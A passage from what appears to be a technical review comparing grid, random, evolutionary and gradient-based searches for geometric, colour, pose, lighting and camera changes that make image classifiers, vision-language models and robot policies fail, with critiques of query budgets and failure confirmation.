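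A software implementation can also run a different test under the same name. The spatial attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) applies the same rotation and shift to every image in a batch, and searches a grid for the setting that gives the lowest average accuracy. This is the same as the original test when the batch contains one image. With a thousand images, the measured accuracy can be much higher than it would be if each image got its own worst setting.

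GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), uses fewer queries than a fixed grid. It scales the allowed set of transformations to a cube and runs the model at the centre. It then tries two points along each axis, one on either side of the centre, and divides the cube into smaller boxes around them. For rotation and shift, this first round takes seven queries. The method keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain the worst result, judging by their size and the local slope of the measured values, and stops after a preset number of queries. It uses only forward passes, so an outsider who receives the model's scores can run it.

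### Random and evolutionary search over colour changes

A grid is impractical when the tester also has to choose which transforms to apply and in what order. Volpi and Murino compared random search with their genetic search on lists of three or five colour transforms. Each evaluation measured accuracy on a whole set of images under one list.

The experiments covered digit and object classifiers, a network that labels every pixel of street scenes from the CamVid dataset, and a widely used face-detection library. The table gives the accuracy under the worst list of transformations each search found, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The evaluation counts for evolutionary search include all the repeated runs from which the best result was taken.

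| Task | Items in list | Unchanged | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% (10,000) | 12.2% (6,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% (1,000) | 56.5% (3,030) |
| Street scenes | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% (500) | 31.1% (1,530) |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% (15,000) | 70.5% (6,060) |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% (15,000) | 17.4% (6,060) |

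Evolutionary search beat random search in every experiment, but the two never had equal budgets. On CIFAR-10 and street scenes, evolutionary search had about three times as many evaluations, so those results give little evidence about which method is more efficient. The MNIST and face-detection results are better evidence, because there evolutionary search won with about half as many evaluations as random search.

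Genetic search had the largest advantage over random search for lists of five transforms, where a search can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. It can keep a damaging pair of transforms and vary the other three, while random search has to find all five at once. On MNIST, Volpi and Murino also measured how many evaluations the genetic search needed to push accuracy below the level that only one random list in a thousand reaches. It needed about 310 on average, about a third of the 1,000 that random search would need.

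The face-detection results also varied a lot. With five transforms, accuracy under the worst evolved list had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across four sets of photographs, compared with 1.4 points for random search. Some of the failures may not be fair tests of the detector, because Volpi and Murino noticed that it tended to fail when the colour changes had hidden or damaged features such as the nose.

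Their training experiments compared the two searches on much more equal terms. Periodically during training, they searched for a damaging list and added it to the changes that the model saw. Random search had 100 evaluations each time and evolutionary search had 110. With so few evaluations, the choice of search made little reliable difference. On MNIST and street scenes, the resulting models were about equally robust. On CIFAR-10, models trained with evolved lists kept 91.3% accuracy under the evolutionary test, compared with 86.7% for those trained with random lists, but the 86.7% figure had a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs.

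### Gradient steps through a chain of transforms

Hsiung and colleagues used gradients to search over five transforms applied in sequence: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Hue could move anywhere on the colour wheel, and rotation could reach 10 degrees in either direction. Saturation and contrast could change by up to 30%, and brightness by up to 20% of its full scale.

The component-wise PGD attack handles one transform at a time. It sets the first transform to a random value in its range, takes ten gradient steps to raise the loss, and passes the changed image to the next transform. Each rotation step is 2.5 degrees, so eight steps can cross the whole range. The attack stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

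The five transforms can be applied in 120 orders, and choosing among them is a discrete problem with no gradient. A table of weights makes the choice continuous. It has one row for each position in the chain and one column for each transform. At each position, the program blends the outputs of all five transforms using that row's weights. For example, if the first row gives hue a weight of 0.6 and rotation 0.4, the blended image is 60% the recoloured version and 40% the rotated one.

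The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can identify which weights would raise the loss. The program adjusts them and rescales the table so that every row and column sums to 1. It then reruns component-wise PGD in the order that best fits the weights.

A standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% accuracy to 59.7% when the transforms came in random order and to 44.2% when the program learned the order. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 76.1%, 31.2% and 20.6%. Learning the order takes extra computation, so part of the further drop may come from the larger budget. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023), learning the order instead of fixing it raised the success rate on one CIFAR-10 network from 53.4% to 77.7%, but increased the running time from 51 to 381 seconds.

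Accuracy on ImageNet fell further with each transform added. Changing only the hue reduced it from 76.1% to 50.9%. Adding saturation brought it to 45.8%, then rotation to 33.4%, brightness to 25.8% and contrast to 21.1%. Hue is a single number, so a tester could search it at 10-degree intervals with 36 queries and no gradients.

Optimising all five parameters together worked less well than optimising them one at a time. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, with the transforms applied in random order, the joint search succeeded on 25.1% of images, compared with about 37% for the component-wise search. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that more variables make the problem harder. But the component-wise search takes ten steps for each transform, and they give no step count for the joint search, so the joint search may also have had fewer steps.

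They also compared component-wise PGD with a grid search, this time using a fixed order and five random starts for each transform. PGD found more failures with less computation. With five transforms, ten steps and five starts, it takes 250 gradient steps, or about 500 passes through the model. A grid over five transforms needs 3,125 queries with five values per transform and 100,000 with ten.

This reverses the result for rotation and shift, for at least two plausible reasons. The space has five parameters instead of three, so a grid needs many more passes to cover it, and PGD had several starts. The experiment didn't include random search, so it doesn't show whether PGD is better. With 500 passes available, the obvious comparison would be 500 random draws from the same five ranges.

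### Evolving the chain itself

Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches. An evolutionary search chose the chain of transforms, and gradient steps set the strength of each one, so the method still needs the model's weights. A chain could repeat a transform, but each copy then had a smaller range. For example, a chain could use two rotations of up to 5 degrees each instead of one of up to 10.

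The search looked for chains of transforms that lowered the model's accuracy while keeping the changed images close to the originals. It evolved a population of 20 chains for 20 generations. It also ran a neighbourhood search on promising chains, trying every alternative transform at each position in turn. Excluding the neighbourhood search, this required 420 evaluations, each on 500 CIFAR-10 images or 100 ImageNet images.

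The best CIFAR-10 chain had seven items: rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation and brightness. With one gradient step per item, it succeeded on 67.7% of images against the network used for the search. Hsiung and colleagues' five transforms, applied in a fixed order with two steps each, succeeded on 53.4%. The same evolved chain also raised the success rate on four other networks by 18 to 22 percentage points.

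The two methods use fairly similar amounts of computation to attack an image, and if anything the comparison gives the older method an advantage, because it took ten gradient steps instead of seven. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the chain. This matters little to someone who will reuse the chain on many images and models, but in a single small test the search could use more computation than the chain saves.

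Sun and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to extra random starts, since each repeated transform begins at a new random value. They tested this with rotation alone on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks. Accuracy was 61.6% with one rotation and one gradient step, 61.3% with one rotation and two steps, and 60.3% with three smaller rotations of one step each. The results fit their explanation, but the effect is small. Each rotation also blends neighbouring pixels again, so the extra blur could explain some of the drop.

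They also compared neighbourhood search with random search on an ImageNet model trained against per-pixel attacks. When chains could vary in length, random search found one with a 43.6% success rate and neighbourhood search found one with 55.0%. When each of the five transforms appeared exactly once, the rates were 25.8% and 32.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of chains each search tried. In the second case only 120 chains are possible, so random search could have done worse only if it tried too few of them or the measurements were noisy. Either problem would weaken the evidence for neighbourhood search.

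### Tests on newer models

All these comparisons used image classifiers and similar networks from 2023 or earlier, and the central one used networks from the 2010s. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have since replaced these networks for many tasks. Recent studies show that simple image changes still cause trouble for vision-language models, but those studies took the changes from preset lists.

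*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures how well vision-language models handle damaged or distorted images, and finds that robustness doesn't simply follow from the number of parameters. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether a model can identify which of four angles a photograph has been rotated by, whereas a robustness test checks whether the model's answer stays the same when the image is rotated.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models fail systematically on tasks with transformed characters, and examines how Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons about 90-degree rotations. Giving the models worked examples, or a picture of a character at four angles, helped only partly. The more capable models became better at recognising true matches but also accepted more false ones.

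None of the three studies searches for the worst angle or compares search methods, so they don't show whether ten random draws would still beat PGD on a current model. Repeating the original experiment on a model with public weights would take little compute, about 1,600 passes per image for the full grid and two PGD runs.

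## Experiments with object pose, camera and lighting

To test how a model responds when an object turns round, researchers build the scene on a computer, with a 3D model of the object, a camera and one or more lights. A program called a renderer then draws what the camera would see. Rotating a photograph isn't enough, because the photograph doesn't show the object's other side.

The transform parameters here are physical quantities, such as the object's distance or the brightness of a lamp. The tester can set each one exactly, keep everything else fixed, and re-render any failure later. The tester also knows the correct label in advance because they chose the object.

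The rendered images have to be realistic enough for the model to recognise objects from ordinary viewpoints. Alcorn and colleagues checked this with 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found on or near roads. They rendered each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints, and Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the images correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

### Why renderer gradients are hard to use

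PGD over an object's pose needs the derivative of every pixel with respect to that pose, and standard renderers don't provide it. They represent an object as a mesh of small triangles, work out which triangle covers each pixel, and give the pixel that triangle's colour. Suppose a pixel lies just outside the edge of a yellow bus on a grey background. Moving the bus slightly doesn't change the pixel's colour until the edge crosses it, when it switches abruptly from grey to yellow. The derivative is zero before and after the switch and undefined at it, so a gradient computed this way doesn't capture how the bus's outline moves.

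Differentiable renderers avoid this problem in various ways. The one that Alcorn and colleagues tried replaces the sudden switch with a gradual blend. Its gradients were noisy, and it was several orders of magnitude slower than the standard renderer. Alcorn and colleagues got better results by splitting each object's rotation into a chain of 50 rotations and following the gradient for all of them. Viewing the object through six cameras at once lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% on a model of a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% on a tiger cat.

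Two other groups had differentiable renderers but ended up searching without their gradients. Madan and colleagues report that gradient descent "struggled" to find failures in their scenes, but give no figures. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) used neural radiance fields in *ViewFool*. These networks learn an object's colour and density at every point in space from photographs, and can then render it from new angles. Rendering is differentiable, but computing the gradient for one 400-by-400 image took more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, which was more than they had.

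Estimating the gradient from queries avoids differentiating the renderer or accessing the model's weights. However, it requires rendering more images, and rendering an image can take longer than running the model on it.

### Random search and finite differences on object poses

Inception-v3 misclassified objects in almost any random pose. Even when Alcorn and colleagues started from a correctly classified pose and changed one parameter at random, the typical failure rate ranged from 42% for a sideways move to 83% for a change in pitch. They therefore compared search methods on a harder task, making the model choose a particular wrong label.

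For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that came up most often in random poses. Every search began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances from the camera, and then ran for 100 iterations. Random search narrowed the distances to the most promising range and drew one new pose per iteration. The two gradient searches started from the best of the initial poses.

| Search | Median share of trials that hit the target | Median probability reached for the target |
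|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Central differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 |

Central differences look clearly better than random search here, but they used at least 2,100 images per trial, compared with about 400 for random search. With angles encoded as pairs, the central-difference search had nine parameters and needed 18 images per step. Each trial ran for 100 steps, in addition to the 300 initial poses.

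Running the random search twice would take about 800 images. If one run hits a target 78% of the time and the runs are independent, both miss it 0.22² = 4.8% of the time, so the hit rate would be about 95%. This is slightly above the hit rate of central differences and takes less than half as many images. The calculation assumes that each trial drew its own starting poses.

The gradient search might also have done well with a smaller budget. It ran all 100 steps even if it reached the target label early, and Alcorn and colleagues don't report how many steps it usually needed. The choice of targets helped random search, because the targets were labels that come up often in random poses. For a label that appears only in a narrow range of poses, gradient search from a promising start could be worth the extra images.

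The 32% for renderer gradients is not directly comparable with the other two figures. The differentiable renderer needed different light settings, which Alcorn and colleagues adjusted by eye. It also didn't automatically subdivide the mesh into smaller triangles, so they did that beforehand, raising the average number of triangles per object from about 10,000 to 148,000. The two renderers' images still differed slightly. The targets came from images made with the standard renderer, so some of those labels may have been rarer in the differentiable renderer's images.

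Alcorn and colleagues still believe that finite differences give better gradients, because finite differences also worked better in preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer. That would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't give the results.

### Seven searches with about the same number of queries

Park and Park avoided both problems. They gave every search about the same number of queries, and their models take 3D points directly, so no renderer is involved. Rotating the object multiplies the coordinates of its points by a matrix, an operation with an exact derivative, so if gradient search does badly, noisy renderer gradients can't be the reason.

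The searches were meant to undo a rotation that had lowered the model's performance. The table shows how much of the lost performance each search recovered when the model labelled the parts of objects in arbitrary orientations. The results for about 300 queries come from a separate comparison.

| Search | 60 queries | 120 queries | 240 queries | About 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 41% | 46% | 56% | 57% |
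| CMA-ES | 52% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Random search | 42% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
| SPSA | – | – | – | 27% |
| Score-function estimator | – | – | – | 19% |
| Natural evolution strategies | – | – | – | 18% |
| Central differences | – | – | – | 17% |

The score-function estimator resembles natural evolution strategies, but compares each random trial with a running average instead of with a trial in the opposite direction.

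CMA-ES did about as well with 60 queries as random search did with 240 to 300. With 300 queries, the three methods that search the whole space were within 4 percentage points of each other, so learning from earlier results helped most when queries were scarce. The differences at 300 queries may be partly noise, since the CMA-ES score fell by a point when it was given 240 queries instead of 120.

If the four gradient estimators divided the budget evenly among their three random starts, each run had about 100 queries, enough for 50 steps of SPSA, 16 of central differences, or 12 of the other two. This could explain why SPSA did best of the four, even though its gradient estimates were the roughest.

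The gap remained when Park and Park used exact gradients, taking 20 steps from each of three starting points. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true labels for parts and rooms, and accuracy for whole objects.

| Task | Rotated input | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | Best available pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of objects | 0.351 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.845 |
| Labelling tilted rooms | 0.338 | 0.440 | 0.523 | 0.752 |
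| Classifying whole objects | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.861 |

On whole objects, gradient ascent recovered about 3% of the possible gain, while CMA-ES recovered 31%. The shape of the score is probably part of the reason, since Park and Park found several peaks for each object when they measured confidence across a range of rotations.

Park and Park then ran the methods for more evaluations on a smaller set of objects. After 512 evaluations, gradient ascent reached a score of 0.494, random search 0.522 and CMA-ES 0.574. In another test, they raised the number of evaluations from 32 to 128 and then to 8,192. Gradient ascent barely improved. Random search rose from 0.541 to 0.575 and then fell to 0.567, and CMA-ES rose from 0.552 to 0.602 and then fell to 0.577. According to the table's caption, the results are comparable only within each method, although Park and Park also compare them across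 methods in their discussion.

These searches could get worse with more queries because they kept the pose with the highest confidence, and a model can be very confident and wrong. With thousands of tries, they found poses that raised confidence without improving the labels.

### What this implies for finding failures

This last problem does not affect a tester who knows the correct label, because a wrong answer confirms a failure. More queries can only add to the failures found, so the point at which Park and Park's methods stopped improving does not show how many queries a robustness test needs.

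The recovery percentages don't carry over either, but the evidence about local peaks is more useful. These models work well in a small share of poses, and the search has to find one of them. Finding a rare failure in a model that usually works is much the same problem with the score's sign reversed. If the score has many peaks in both cases, a search that tries widely separated settings should have a similar advantage. Engstrom and colleagues did look for failures, and their results for rotated photographs are consistent with this.

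A narrow range of allowed transformations could reduce this advantage. Park and Park searched every possible rotation, a range wide enough for the loss to have several separate peaks. If a camera can tilt by only 5 degrees, the loss may slope in one direction across the whole range, and a few gradient steps would be enough.

### Failures close to a correctly classified view

Madan and colleagues looked for failures near images that the model had classified correctly, keeping the camera and light settings within the ranges used in training. They used about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, with the settings spread evenly over the chosen ranges. A viewpoint outside the training range therefore could not explain a failure.

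CMA-ES varied either the ten camera parameters or the lighting parameters. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, it found failures for 71% of images by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the range. It found failures for 42% of images by changing the lights, with an average change of 6.52%. The table compares these rates with each network's accuracy on random views of the objects it had trained on.

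| Network | Accuracy on random views | Failures found by moving the camera | Failures found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The search generally found more failures on networks that were less accurate on random views. The last three networks in the table are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Madan and colleagues describe transformers as far worse affected by the search, but the transformers were also much less accurate before it, so the table doesn't show that they are especially vulnerable to small camera movements.

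Random search would probably have found many failures too, though not necessarily nearby ones. ResNet-18 misclassifies a quarter of random views. If every object had that failure rate, ten random camera settings would include a failure 94% of the time. The objects surely differ, which would lower that figure, but 71% is still not a high rate for a search that could use the whole range. The small size of the camera movements needed to cause failures is more informative than the 71% rate.

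Madan and colleagues didn't compare CMA-ES with random changes of a similar size, so their experiment doesn't show that CMA-ES was good at finding nearby failures. With Hansen's recommended population of ten, their limit of 15 generations would allow at most 150 images. A random search with 150 small changes around each starting view would be easy to run.

The samples were also small because rendering the images was slow. Each rate comes from 20 images, averaged over ten repeats. Even if all 200 attempts used different images, the 71% could be off by about 6 percentage points by chance. The gap between ResNet-18 and the transformers is larger than that, but some of the smaller gaps in the table are not.

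Madan and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates slightly different views from a single picture. They found small changes of viewpoint that caused ResNet-18 and CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, to misclassify images. They reported individual examples but no failure rate, and excluded blurry images that the view-generating model had failed to produce properly.

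### Whether PGD needs many dimensions

Madan and colleagues use CMA-ES partly because, they say, PGD finds failures within the training distribution only when the data has more than 60 dimensions. They cite *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which studied a much simpler problem. The networks in that study had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

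In 500 dimensions, PGD was far better than random search at finding errors. Gilmer and colleagues tested one network on 20 million random points and found no errors. They then ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The failing region was very small, but gradients led to it from a wide area around it, which is when gradient steps are worth computing.

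Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 10 and 100 dimensions. Below 100, PGD eventually stopped finding errors as training continued. This threshold is higher than the 60 that Madan and colleagues give. Gilmer and colleagues warn, however, that a failed search does not prove that there are no errors. Alternatively, the networks may have become so accurate that PGD had little or nothing to find.

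Madan and colleagues' own results make that second explanation more plausible. They trained networks to separate points from two boxes and used CMA-ES to search for errors. In 20 dimensions, CMA-ES found errors near almost every test point until the training set became very large, when some networks became robust. One of these robust networks was trained on 100,000 points. Gilmer and colleagues trained their 500-dimensional network on 50 million points and used the same training procedure in lower dimensions.

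The two studies used different data and different networks. Madan and colleagues don't report running PGD on the networks in which CMA-ES found errors, so we can't tell whether PGD would have missed those errors.

The threshold also applies to the number of values that enter the network, not the number of transform parameters. A search over ten camera settings still gives the classifier an image with thousands of values. Engstrom and colleagues' PGD searched over only three parameters and still found many failures on some models, though ten random draws found more.

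### Finding whole regions of bad viewpoints

ViewFool, a method by Dong and colleagues, searches for regions in which most viewpoints cause a failure, because a person holding a camera can't match an exact position and angle. It represents a region as a bell-shaped distribution over three camera angles and three position shifts. It draws viewpoints from the distribution, measures the model's loss on each, and moves the distribution towards higher losses with a form of natural evolution strategies. The objective also rewards variety, which stops the distribution from shrinking to a point.

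The method was tested on 100 objects. The table gives the failure rate for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. The last column shows the results of rendering the original 3D model, instead of its learned copy, from the viewpoint at the centre of the distribution.

| Camera changes | Random search | Views from ViewFool's distribution | Central view | Original object, central view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
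| Position only | 38% | 55% | 67% | 46% |
| Angle only | 52% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |

The random-search row has no figure for a single best viewpoint, so it seems to give the average failure rate over random views. Comparing that rate with ViewFool's shows how much more reliably ViewFool's regions cause failures, but not how many objects a random search would miss. ViewFool drew 50 viewpoints in each of 100 iterations, or 5,000 per object. With 5,000 random views, a tester would have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure on any object that the model gets wrong from at least 0.06% of the allowed viewpoints.

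Random search might still be worse at finding a region of views where the model keeps failing when the camera moves slightly. To compare the methods on this, a tester could sample more views around the worst of the 5,000 random views and measure how often the model fails on them.

The variety bonus seems to help failures transfer from the learned copy to the original object. With both kinds of camera change, adding the bonus lowered the failure rate within ResNet-50's distribution from 92% to 89%, but raised it on the original objects from 87% to 91%. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the rate on the original objects rose from 77% to 88%.

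A single bell-shaped distribution can describe only one cluster of failures. Ruan (2023) argues in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that this is inadequate when the loss has several local maxima, and that ViewFool is too slow to use in training. Dong and colleagues had suggested running ViewFool from several starting points or using a mixture of distributions. The first option needs no change to the method, but ten runs would take 50,000 images per object.

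### Searching for conditions that make robots fail

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. For a robot, failure usually means failing a whole task, so evaluating one setting requires a complete attempt at the task, with many runs of the model.

Their search used CMA-ES in a simulator and varied one kind of condition at a time:

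- an object's orientation, with three angles
- a light's position, spread and brightness, with four parameters
- the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table, with two parameters

Liu and colleagues scored each setting by how much the robot's movements differed from those in the unchanged scene, because success or failure alone would give the search little guidance. They added a large bonus if the task failed, since a robot can move differently and still complete the task.

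The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second is for settings the search found.

| Model | Unchanged scene | Object orientation | Lighting | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
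| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

π0.5 failed 12% of the time with random pictures on the table, but the search found positions that raised its failure rate to 46%. Random testing would have missed these positions. Changes in lighting affected π0.5 much less. The search may have missed worse lighting, although the same method found lighting that harmed the performance of the other three models.

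These results have the same limitation as ViewFool's. The search tried ten settings in each of 50 iterations, or 500 in all, while the random baseline used unselected settings. Part of the difference may come from choosing the worst of many tries. Liu and colleagues conclude that optimisation is "strictly necessary" to find the limits of these models, but showing that would require a comparison with a random search that also keeps the worst of 500 settings.

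In that comparison, a random search might pick a setting where the robot failed only by chance, so the tester should repeat the task at that setting before recording a failure rate.

Another test suggests that the worst orientations occupy a fairly small part of the range. For one group of tasks, π0.5 failed in 98% of attempts with object orientations drawn from the distribution the search found. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random orientations. The failure rate also rose steadily during the search, reaching 93% after 40 iterations, so the search was probably learning something about where the failures were.

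However, objects could be placed in any orientation, including on their side. Some orientations could make a task impossible for any robot, such as putting something into an upside-down bowl, and the failure rate would include those cases. This problem affects the lighting and picture tests less because they don't change the objects' poses.

Liu and colleagues then trained π0.5 on the conditions they found. When they searched again, the average failure rate fell from 86% to 57% for orientation and from 46% to 24% for the picture, while failures in unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. Training on these conditions therefore helped, though a random search might have found equally useful ones.

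Their search left the camera in place, but tests on physical robots suggest that moving it can matter a great deal. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained on several camera positions succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand when the camera was in a new position. A different training method raised this to 14 of 30, and a robot trained with that method succeeded in every attempt at a task with a laptop lid.

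The camera positions in that test were fixed in advance. Searching for the worst one on a real robot would be hard because estimating the success rate at each position takes many attempts. Five successes in 30 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Even at that precision, a search that tried 500 camera positions with 30 attempts at each would take 15,000 attempts, and someone would have to reset the scene after every one.

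## Tests of models reached only through an interface

Every query to a commercial model costs money, so testers search much less. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per input in each stage of their test on models they ran themselves, but only 50 on two paid models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of rotations and shifts would take more than 15 times as many queries for a single image.

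The tester of a paid service has no true gradients and may not see scores either. The tester can get a rough score by asking the same question many times, but only if the service chooses its answers partly at random. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides code that estimates a closed model's probabilities in this way. With 100 repeats, an estimate near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Scoring ten settings would take 1,000 queries, and the tester still couldn't rank settings that differ by only a few points.

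### Searching for geometric failures in Jev

Jev, the decision model from TypeSafe AI, returns scores. Zeng and colleagues tested version 1.14.0 on 800 images and 3,200 questions from eight scenarios, including retail and agriculture. They tried four kinds of manipulation: added text, false visual evidence, misleading highlights, and geometric transforms such as rotation and changes of perspective.

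Each parameter has a discrete set of values. The search tries candidate settings and ranks them by the model's scores, even before any of them has caused a failure. It then makes new candidates by changing several parameters together (joint mutation) and by combining parts of good settings (recombination). It also explores other settings to avoid staying near a local maximum.

The scores depend on the type of question. In Choice questions the model picks an option, in Score questions it gives a rating, and in Box questions it marks where an object is. A fourth type is called Noul. For Box questions, the search uses the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a rotation reduces the overlap from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop indicates that the search is getting closer to a failure, even if the answer still counts as correct.

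The table gives the success rates of geometric transforms on Jev. The last column comes from a separate test that applied a single setting, found on training images, to new images.

| Question type | Fixed settings | Search for each image | One setting reused on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 55.1% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| Choice | 29.3% | 52.2% | 36.8% |
| Score | 24.5% | 41.5% | 28.8% |
| Noul | 27.4% | 39.3% | 27.6% |

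The search results include every failure that the fixed settings had already found, so they could not show fewer failures. The rate at which the search broke answers that had survived the fixed settings is more useful. It was about 32% for Box and Choice answers, 23% for Score answers and 16% for Noul answers.

Geometric transforms hurt performance most on Box questions, but those questions are also the hardest to score fairly. Rotating an image moves the object, so the tester has to move the correct box too. If a 100-by-50 box is rotated by 15 degrees, the upright box drawn around it has about 60% more area. A correct box derived this way can be much looser than one drawn around the object itself, so the tester could count a good answer as a failure.

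The search also raised the success rate on the five other models that answer Box questions. The rate rose from 43.7% to 62.0% on d3-ultra and from 29.3% to 58.7% on Valen-Decision-1.5-4B. Some of the larger gains are probably based on very few images. For example, the rise from 33.3% to 77.8% on H2O-Lightning-4B would be consistent with an increase from 3 to 7 failures out of 9.

### What the scores contribute

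Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the search one at a time and gave every version the same query budget. These averages cover all four kinds of manipulation and all four question types:

| Version | Average success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no search | 36.1% | – |
| Search without score feedback | 38.6% | 13.6 |
| Search without joint mutation and recombination | 42.7% | 11.4 |
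| Search without exploration | 45.3% | 10.5 |
| Full search | 50.75% | 7.2 |

Without the scores, the search hardly improved on the fixed settings. If that version also kept the failures the fixed settings had found, it added only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for the full search. More tries alone therefore account for little of the gain. A tester who saw only Jev's answers would be searching under much the same conditions, without scores to guide the search.

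That version is only a rough stand-in for random search, however, because an evolutionary search without scores can do worse than random draws.

The reported query counts probably understate how many queries the searches need. All versions had the same budget, which must have been at least 13.6 queries because one version averaged that many. The full search failed on about 49% of attempts. If every failure had used the whole budget, failures would have contributed at least 6.7 queries to the average of 7.2, leaving about one query for each success. More likely, the averages cover only successful searches, or the search can stop before the budget runs out. A similar study may need more than 7.2 queries per image.

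The study compares the method with random search at matched budgets but doesn't test any form of PGD. It shows that scores help an evolutionary search, but not whether following an estimated gradient would work better or worse. With central differences over three parameters, 7.2 queries would allow PGD only one step, and Jev's parameters were discrete anyway.

A fairer test would use a model with public weights and treat angle and perspective as continuous. H2O-Lightning-4B may be suitable because it has a page on Hugging Face, where developers share model weights. The tester could then run PGD with exact gradients, PGD with estimated gradients, Zeng and colleagues' search, and random draws on the same images.

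### Reusing one setting

On Box questions, a single setting reused on new images had a success rate of 70.4%, compared with 69.6% for a separate search on each image. The two tests used different sets of images, so this small difference is not meaningful. Once the tester has found the shared setting, each new image needs only one query, plus any repeats to confirm the result.

Separate searches did clearly better on the other three question types. On Choice questions, for example, they reached 52.2%, compared with 36.8% for the shared setting. Failures on these three types seem to depend more on the individual image.

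With misleading highlights on Choice questions, one reused setting succeeded on 73.0% of new images, while image-by-image search succeeded on only 58.2%. If both tests allowed the same settings and the images were equally hard, the short searches must have missed many failures, because a thorough search would also have found the shared setting. Trying the shared setting first, then searching only the images where it doesn't succeed, would improve the test with little extra computation.

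Geometric settings also worked in scenarios other than the one they came from. Their average success rate was 40.9% on new images from the same scenario and 40.1% in other scenarios. Success varied more with the target scenario. Settings from other scenarios succeeded on 67.7% to 75.1% of retail cases, but on only 19.8% to 21.0% of agriculture cases. The narrow range within each target suggests that the searches found settings of about equal strength, and that some kinds of image are much easier to break.

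### Separating failures from ordinary variation

Some services give different answers to identical queries, and a search makes this problem worse because it looks for wrong answers and stops at the first one. Suppose a model gets an image wrong 3% of the time and the transformation settings have no effect. A search that tries 14 settings then has a 35% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

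Zeng and colleagues count a failure only if it occurs in at least two of up to three evaluations. In the example, this lowers the chance of a false failure from 35% to about 2.5%. But the rule helps much less with borderline images. If the model gets an image wrong half the time, a first wrong answer has a 75% chance of being confirmed.

Borderline images can also enter the test by luck. An image that the model classifies correctly half the time has an even chance of passing the initial check for a correct answer. If the model later misclassifies it, the error looks like an effect of the transform.

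To account for random variation in the commercial models' answers, Duan and colleagues ran both the original and the changed input five more times. They counted a failure only if the original was right in at least three of the five repeats and the changed input was wrong in at least three. Even at the least random setting each service allowed, the answers to between 2.3% and 4.7% of unchanged inputs varied, depending on the model and task. Each group had only 38 to 45 inputs, so those percentages represent one or two inputs per group, or 8 out of 251 overall.

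Repeating the failing inputs can take almost as many queries as the search. When Duan and colleagues combined image changes with rewritten questions, they found about 8.6 confirmed failures per image in 50 queries to GPT-4o mini on one task. Repeating those inputs five times each takes about 43 more queries per image, beyond the budget of 50. Their method edits a compressed encoding of the image rather than varying an angle or a shift, so the failure count is weak evidence of what a search over geometric transforms would find. The confirmation procedure would work with any kind of search.

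### Fixed lists of image changes

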